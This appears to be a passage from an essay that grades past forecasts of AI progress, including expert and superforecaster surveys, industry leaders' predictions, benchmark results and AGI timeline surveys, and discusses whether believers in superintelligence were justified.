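In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events in several fields, including AI. Some were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world politics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results before they happened.

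| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the four results, the superforecasters by more. Each result was only two to four times more likely on the experts' view than on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make all four together about 65 times more likely on the experts' view. But better language models helped to cause all of them, so they were closer to one surprise than to four.

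The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't underestimating technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

People who did well on these short-run questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Someone's accurate forecast of a mathematics score therefore gives little reason to trust their predictions about a superintelligence.

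### Forecasts since 2024

The writer Benjamin Todd scored a more recent set of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that most people had again expected too little progress.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
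| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast was almost thirty years too late. The researchers made it in December 2024, and OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, less than two years later. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy" when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025.

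An early success can be consistent with a cautious forecast. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. But if the chance was the same each year, 60 percent over fifteen years is only about 6 percent a year, so a success within the first year should have surprised the experts.

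Todd attributes his errors to a change in the trend. Progress had sped up after 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster pace continued. His score doesn't fully vindicate believers, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and that question is still open.

### Where the optimists were wrong

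The leaders of AI companies erred in the opposite direction. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. By August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by then. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so one in five doesn't measure the success rate of optimists in general. Amodei's prediction was also fairly close at his own company, where Claude was writing more than 80 percent of new code by May 2026.

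The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a worse mistake in 2016, when he predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a 2026 interview in which he gave two reasons why it hadn't. The first was that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. The second was that he had misjudged the profession by basing his idea of it on one former student, who disliked company and spent his days interpreting images.

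### Paid work and open-ended research

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, rather than on isolated skills. It measures how often people judge an agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index was introduced. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

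A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is remarkable, but the agent still fell short on almost 59 percent of projects. A company that replaced its freelancers with the agent would have to find and redo those projects. Each project also comes with a client's brief, whereas a researcher often has to decide what is worth trying.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see open-ended research as the main weakness. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think most tests of that prospect use tasks with easily checked answers, with a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the experiment with better models, which could remove their doubt.

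They also expect human institutions to limit how fast AI changes society. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly a machine designs it. The economy so far fits this view. Todd finds no large effect on output or employment, and Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement were right but that the promised upheaval has not happened. This is evidence against a rapid transformation of the economy, but weaker evidence against superintelligence, which could exist in a laboratory before most businesses had changed anything.

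### Signs of an intelligence explosion

By the end of 2026, machines equal or surpass people at many intellectual tasks, including some that only a few people in the world could attempt. That strongly supports the claim that people can build human-level AI. But proposition S requires machines vastly more intelligent than people, and an agent that falls short on most freelance projects doesn't meet that standard.

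There is some evidence of the feedback that Good described. According to a METR assessment that Williams cites, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and AI is probably causing most of the current acceleration. Faster improvement alone would be weaker evidence, because extra staff and chips could explain it.

An explosion would take more than one doubling of the rate, though. The better models would have to raise it again, and so would their successors. People also still choose most of the research problems, so no machine has yet taken over the whole job of building the next one.

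At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed calling AI "super intelligence" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). The proposal makes the vocabulary less helpful, because under that name every chatbot would be a superintelligence and S would come true without any machine becoming more capable.

### What people expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

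It would be easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. But the date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' answers imply

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or about a 40 percent chance by 2050. By 2065 the chance is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. On Chisholm's scale, the typical expert therefore finds human-level AI this century probable, which is the grade that the fideism paper denied to Chalmers's first premise. The panel also answered before the mathematical results of the autumn.

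People inside AI companies expect much faster progress. For *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic questioned 1,334 of its staff, and Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. The public's figure rose to 44 percent in another survey a month later.

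Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do today. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought a current system could plan, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. They disagreed about how fast it will improve. Depending on the task, between 19 and 40 percent of the public said AI would never manage it, compared with no more than 2 percent of the staff.

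Anthropic's employees use the newest models every day, sometimes before release, so they may know more about the pace of improvement. They also earn their living from a company whose value depends on that pace, and people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for a job there. The survey can't separate these explanations. The answers do show that people can believe in rapid progress and still reject the most extreme forecasts. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the survey, the staff's answers imply economic growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 2.2 percent last year. At that rate the economy would double in about four and a half years, which is extraordinarily fast but far slower than Hanson's one or two weeks.

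### Being right and being justified

Events have not yet vindicated anyone who believed S in 2012. The fideism paper is right that even if vastly superhuman machines arrived in 2030, this would not show that believers had good grounds. A man who dreams of a lottery number and is therefore certain it will win has no good reason for his belief, even if the number wins. His wife, who expected him to lose, would then be wrong but reasonable.

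Kurzweil's case is more complicated than the lottery player's, because his belief in 2029 was more than a lucky guess but was not soundly derived. He told Kapor that reverse-engineering the human brain would produce programs that think like people. The programs that now pass for people learned mainly from enormous quantities of text, without anyone having to copy a brain. If he wins the bet, he will have been right about the date but wrong about the method. He was also right that growing computing power would matter a great deal, and he had good data for that part of his argument.

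How confident believers were matters as much as what they believed. In 2012 it was reasonable to give human-level AI better than even odds by 2100, as Chalmers did, or a chance of between 20 and 80 percent in the next hundred years, as Nielsen did. It was unreasonable to be nearly certain of it by 2029, because nobody then knew how to write the software. Better evidence began to arrive that autumn, when a neural network by Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

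By the same standard, some of the sceptics who turned out to be wrong may still have reasoned well. Events that a forecaster gives a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 attempts, so one Olympiad medal doesn't prove that she reasoned badly. It would be a worse sign if she hadn't learned from it by her next forecast.

### Who has changed their mind

The science writer John Horgan argued against Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit and treated the singularity as a joke. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, says that ChatGPT surprised him and that he now takes the idea seriously, mainly because its supporters have become rich and powerful enough to be dangerous. He still calls it a pseudoscientific fantasy and points out that cancer and mental illness remain unsolved. But a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still need years of trials to cure a disease.

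Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have moved further. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expected people to remain in control of AI as a tool. They already compared AI to electricity, so their belief that it will transform society slowly isn't new. But they have now decided to measure progress towards self-improving AI, which is a real change because they had given that possibility little weight and now treat it as an open question.

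In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus writes that he has always thought predictions of imminent AGI were wrong. He may still be right, and his bets give others a way to check. Bringsjord, speaking to Mind Matters in December 2022, distinguished "shallow AI" from "real AI" and put machine learning largely in the first group. The distinction would be easier to test if he named a task that only real AI could do. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, made a claim that is even harder to test. He wrote in *In the Year 9595* (2012) that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be", which no progress short of the singularity itself could count against.

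Some believers have moved their predicted dates both later and earlier in response to evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, pushed their forecasts for AGI later during 2025. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that they then brought them forward in 2026. If they had only ever moved the date later, that would suggest they were protecting the belief. The scenario has held up fairly well, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it described.

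Kurzweil has kept his predicted date of 2029 for more than twenty years, although hardware improved more slowly than he expected and software developed differently. Those two errors may have cancelled out, or he may not be adjusting the date at all. If no machine has passed his and Kapor's test when their bet ends, his explanation will show which of these is true.
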